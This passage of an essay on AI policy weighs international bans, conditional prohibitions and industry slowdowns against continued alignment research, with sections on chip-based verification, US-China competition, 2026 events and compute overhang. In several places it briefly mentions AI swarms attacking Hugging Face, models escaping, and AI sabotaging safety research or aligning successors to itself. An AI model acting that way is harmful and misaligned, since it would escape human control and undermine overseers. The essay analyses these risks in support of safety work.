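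Soares and Yudkowsky also suggest that AI systems built for biotechnology might speed up augmentation. Such systems would have to be safe, and one that can redesign human genes might also be able to design a pathogen. Alignment research could help make these tools dependable, though limits on what they can do would matter too. If researchers stopped alignment research, the augmentation project would have to do without the tools or use them at greater risk.

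Benson-Tilsen's account of alignment supports the earlier point that some of the research has to happen in sequence. He thinks progress often consists of discovering what a solution cannot look like, and that newcomers have to understand most of the known constraints before they can search in the right place. If he is right, even a large group of brilliant successors could not fully make up for decades in which nobody looked for those constraints.

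A commenter under Bourgon's update made a similar case for uploading. They wanted people to start building the field before any pause in AI development, so that trained researchers would be ready to use the time, particularly if the pause turned out to be short or fragile. The same reasoning applies to alignment, which already has a field of researchers that a moratorium would break up.

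## What would a development ban or a slowdown have to show?

Enhanced researchers could hardly start work before the 2050s, so anyone who wants to leave alignment to them needs governments to delay superintelligence for decades. Others want a delay for different reasons, and some want a much shorter one.

The longest proposed delay is an indefinite international ban. MIRI's draft agreement is one version. PauseAI (2024) proposes another, in which every UN member would sign a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs. The ban would last until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, so it would never end if alignment turned out to be unsolvable.

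In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technology, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed, including Prince Harry, whom the institute quotes in its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement does not specify how long meeting these conditions would take or who would enforce the prohibition.

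Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants only a slowdown, in which companies would keep training stronger models but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

| | Indefinite ban | Prohibition with conditions | Slowdown |
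|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | MIRI, PauseAI | Future of Life Institute | Amodei |
| Time gained | Possibly decades | However long the conditions take | A year or two |
| Work that could continue | Use of existing AI, and smaller training runs | AI development short of superintelligence | Training of stronger models, at a slower pace |
| Purpose of the time | Learning to build superintelligence safely, and preparing society for it | Reaching scientific agreement and winning public support | Letting alignment, security and testing catch up |

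Amodei relies on alignment research most openly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would also use the time gained by a slowdown for interpretability, testing, and what he calls operational excellence.

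Supporters of an indefinite ban need the research too. MIRI's governance team would not lift its restrictions without a strong alignment field, and PauseAI wants its proposed agency to meet regularly about the progress of safety research. PauseAI might accidentally hinder that research, since it suggests requiring approval to train models above a certain size, for example a billion parameters. The small model that Chen's agents repaired was above that size, with about two billion. The Future of Life Institute's statement does not mention alignment research, but scientists could hardly agree that a superintelligence would be safe unless somebody had studied the question.

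Soares and Yudkowsky are the exception. Their plan needs a ban long enough for augmented people to grow up and solve alignment, and it could in principle work without any alignment research before then.

### Could inspectors find a secret project?

A government will not hold back for long if it suspects its rivals are cheating. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft, think inspectors could catch cheating because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would first look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, inspections, spies and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory and require owners to keep any large group of them in monitored buildings. Inspectors would check what the chips there were doing, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of this checking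 automatically.

A group of chips counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft's upper limit for a training run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take about seven hours, and could finish a run a hundred times larger within a month. It would also use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 homes, which is hard to hide.

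Inspectors would have to find nearly all the chips, though. If the world had chips equivalent to 10 million H100s and governments located 99% of them, the missing 1% would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s, still enough for that data centre. This is why Scher and colleagues reject the easier schemes of tracking only new chips or asking owners to declare the ones they have.

After inspectors find a chip, they still have to work out what it is doing. In his talk on the treaty, Scher acknowledged that benign AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work. Under the draft, people could still use existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish use from training. Modern reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use.

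Better algorithms would gradually undermine the system by letting fewer chips do the same work, so the draft restricts some research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of new training methods. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, which would help inspectors, but theoretical work would still be hard to police.

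The case for verification is fairly strong for huge training runs over the next few years, and weaker for later or smaller ones. PauseAI's proposal shows how quickly limits go out of date. One of its thresholds is 10²⁵ operations, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took only about 4 × 10²⁴ to train and was clearly better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. To cover that model, PauseAI would have to rely on its separate rule against models expected to exceed GPT-4, which is harder to check than a count of operations.

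A slowdown requires closer inspection of fewer places. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each leading company with the same sort of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI followed. But Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators inside these companies also cannot find a secret project in another country.

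### The United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two governments to lead a coalition that would use export controls and sanctions against countries outside it, and if necessary disrupt their projects by other means. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* calls national pauses a tragedy of the commons, because each country gains from continuing while everyone shares the danger.

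The six-month estimate probably makes a pause by one country look less workable than it is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers may still overtake them, but would then have to advance without this help. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This makes a slowdown of a year or two without Chinese consent more realistic, but it doesn't help nearly as much with a ban that has to last thirty years.

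People have long disputed whether a treaty is possible. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one person complained that the post assumed international arms control of AI could not work. Another asked whether a moratorium on nuclear arms was possible, or likely, given that world leaders describe AI as a strategic technology they must have. The second commenter was right to separate possibility from likelihood. An agreement between the United States and China is physically possible, and the chip industry would make it unusually easy to verify, but this doesn't show that either country wants one.

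Events in 2026 made some kind of slowdown more likely, but brought a treaty only slightly closer. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up. The software developer Manton Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, noted that a pause would also be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money would keep coming in while its competitors stood still.

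In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but did not say when it should use that option.

By mid-August, frontier AI development looked almost paused. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race in which the drivers slow down behind a safety car, except that no AI company had formally agreed to slow down. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold that month and paused more broadly in September, but this was one company responding to its own security problems, and it could resume whenever it liked.

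In his September essay, Amodei worried that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. That would be a much smaller concession, because a model that a company keeps private can still escape or help to build the next one.

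Neither the American nor the Chinese government was enthusiastic about a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China described the campaign as a Cold War tactic. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips. Those restrictions may make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they make it harder to persuade China that the purpose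 is safety.

Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to keep talking. Trump and six technology companies then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. Neither agreement limits how powerful an AI anyone may build. However, a hotline is a common first step in arms control, and Scher and colleagues also expect to start with confidence-building measures.

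Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, called for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay.

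This is the clearest case so far of a company giving up time specifically to work on alignment and security. It came just after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. Six weeks is only about 6–12% of the year or two Amodei asked for. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours with OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence, which are not yet law either.

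### How long, and who decides?

Anyone who asks for time has to give some reason to think it will be enough. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Because nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that could last for decades and that world leaders could shorten later. Automated research might speed up the work, but they consider it an irresponsible gamble to count on that.

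A hypothetical optimist and pessimist show why Amodei and MIRI reach such different conclusions. The optimist thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment will be ready on the present schedule, a 20% chance that it needs up to two more years, and a 20% chance that it needs between two and thirty. By her estimate, a two-year slowdown raises the chance of success to 60%, and a thirty-year ban raises it to 80%. The pessimist puts the same three chances at 5%, 5% and 50%, so by his estimate the slowdown raises the chance of success to only 10%, while the ban raises it to 60%. Both gain more from the ban if it holds, but the slowdown gives the optimist half of the ban's benefit and the pessimist less than a tenth.

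In his second essay, Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first objection would not apply if everyone stopped. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and suspects he would not. Zvi also complains that Amodei promises to stop if he finds that AI cannot be built safely, but does not explain how he would find out.

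That complaint is about the rule for ending a slowdown, which each company currently sets for itself. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but nobody outside the company can require it to judge that progress by a strict standard.

The Future of Life Institute would let scientists and the public decide when to lift a ban. A scientific consensus is a much higher standard than one company's satisfaction, though it may be hard to say when scientists have reached one. Experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so a few holdouts could keep the ban in place for a long time, and a government tired of waiting could appoint a more agreeable panel. The public seems to support the idea for now. In the institute's polling, which Zvi describes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of people agreed with the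 institute's statement and 5% preferred the status quo. But the people polled didn't have to give anything up to agree, and support might fall if a ban started to delay new medicines.

Other researchers have suggested rules that regulators could apply more mechanically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the American government, roughly from the simplest to the most ambitious:

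- **A temporary pause** on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally.
- **Minimum shares of computing power**, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results companies must publish.
- **A limit on the AI systems that may automate AI research**, for example only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A maximum level of risk**, which independent assessors would estimate, for example less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

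The second option would directly expand alignment research. Auditors would not have to decide which projects count as safety, because a company that used its share to improve capabilities would be giving the results to its competitors. The drawback is that companies would also have to publish any safety result that helps to build stronger AI. The third option would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage safety research or align the next model to itself.

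The fourth option is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year and 21% over two. A company that used its whole allowance during a two-year slowdown would be taking a terrible risk. Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% figure only as an example and admit that such estimates are subjective. Whatever the limit, assessors would need research on how and why AI systems become misaligned before they could say whether a company had met it.

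### What happens when the limits come off?

A ban on training does not get rid of the chips. Companies can keep making more to run existing models for customers, and researchers can keep devising better algorithms. When the ban ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once. This problem, usually called a compute overhang, is one of the main objections to pausing.

If available computing power doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a training run can achieve six times as much each year. The first large run after a two-year pause could therefore be equivalent to one 36 times as large as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have built several models in between and seen what went wrong with each. The options from Lifland and colleagues carry the same risk of a sudden jump. Under the example shares, a company could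 use at most 5% of its computing power for everything except serving customers and published safety work. If Congress repealed the rule, the company could immediately increase the computing power it uses for capabilities up to twentyfold.

The objection has limits. A sudden jump would probably take AI no further than it would have gone without the pause, so even in a bad case the pause delays the danger for a while and then removes some warnings. The pause would also stop large experiments, which teach developers a good deal about algorithms. A government that ends a ban on purpose can raise the limits in small steps, though it can't do this if the ban collapses.

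The agreement in MIRI's draft could collapse quickly because it keeps existing chips for safe uses. Scher and colleagues concede that a country that broke it might need little time to build a superintelligence, but might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. If other countries had a 30% chance each year of discovering and stopping such a project, they would have a 30% chance of stopping a one-year project and about a 97% chance of stopping a ten-year one. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker protection because they wanted people to keep the benefits of present AI and are optimistic about inspection and enforcement.

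The overhang is therefore a serious objection to a ban that leaves a growing stock of chips under weak control, and a lesser one to a ban that also limits chips. In either case, it is a reason to continue alignment research, because if a ban ends suddenly, the first new model may be far more powerful than anything researchers have been able to study, and its developers will have little time to learn from it.

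### Thirty years for certain, or perhaps two

The value of that research depends on how long the ban lasts. Suppose first that a ban is certain to hold for thirty years, after which augmented successors take over and have a 90% chance of aligning a superintelligence from scratch. If unaided researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving the problem before then, they would succeed about 79% of the time, and the successors would succeed in 90% of the remaining cases. The total chance of success would be about 98%, eight percentage points higher than without the thirty years of research.

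Now suppose a ban collapses after two years, before any successors exist, and somebody builds a superintelligence soon afterwards. Suppose also that the chance of success is close to zero without alignment research and about 10% with it. Two years of research under this fragile ban would then add slightly more to the chance of success than thirty years of research under the secure one.

Both numbers are smaller if unaided researchers have only a 0.5% chance of success each year. Thirty years of work under the secure ban then adds about 1.4 points, and two years under the fragile ban adds about one. But each year of research is still around ten times as valuable when the ban is about to fail.

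The case for a research moratorium is also strongest under a secure ban. If successors are almost sure to arrive and succeed, and unaided researchers are almost sure to fail, research has little to add. It could then do more harm than good if it made a good outcome even two percentage points less likely, perhaps because a false breakthrough persuaded governments to lift a ban that would otherwise have held. Someone who believed all this could reasonably want strict limits on some alignment research.

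Nobody will know at the start which kind of ban they have. If there is a 20% chance that the ban will fail after two years, and researchers have the 5% annual chance of success, working through those two years adds about two percentage points to the chance of success, counting only the cases where the ban fails early. Researchers who stop at the start cannot recover those years if the ban fails. If they keep working and the ban survives and looks solid, governments can reconsider the research with better evidence about both the ban and the successors.

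The expected length of a ban should also affect what researchers work on. Those who expect it to fail soon should focus on the kinds of model that companies already know how to build, because developers will go back to those first. A ban that seemed likely to last would give researchers time for slower work, such as developing a basic theory of how minds acquire goals, and for training new researchers. Planning only for a long ban would be rash given the steps taken by the end of 2026: a voluntary accord, a hotline and one company's six-week delay.
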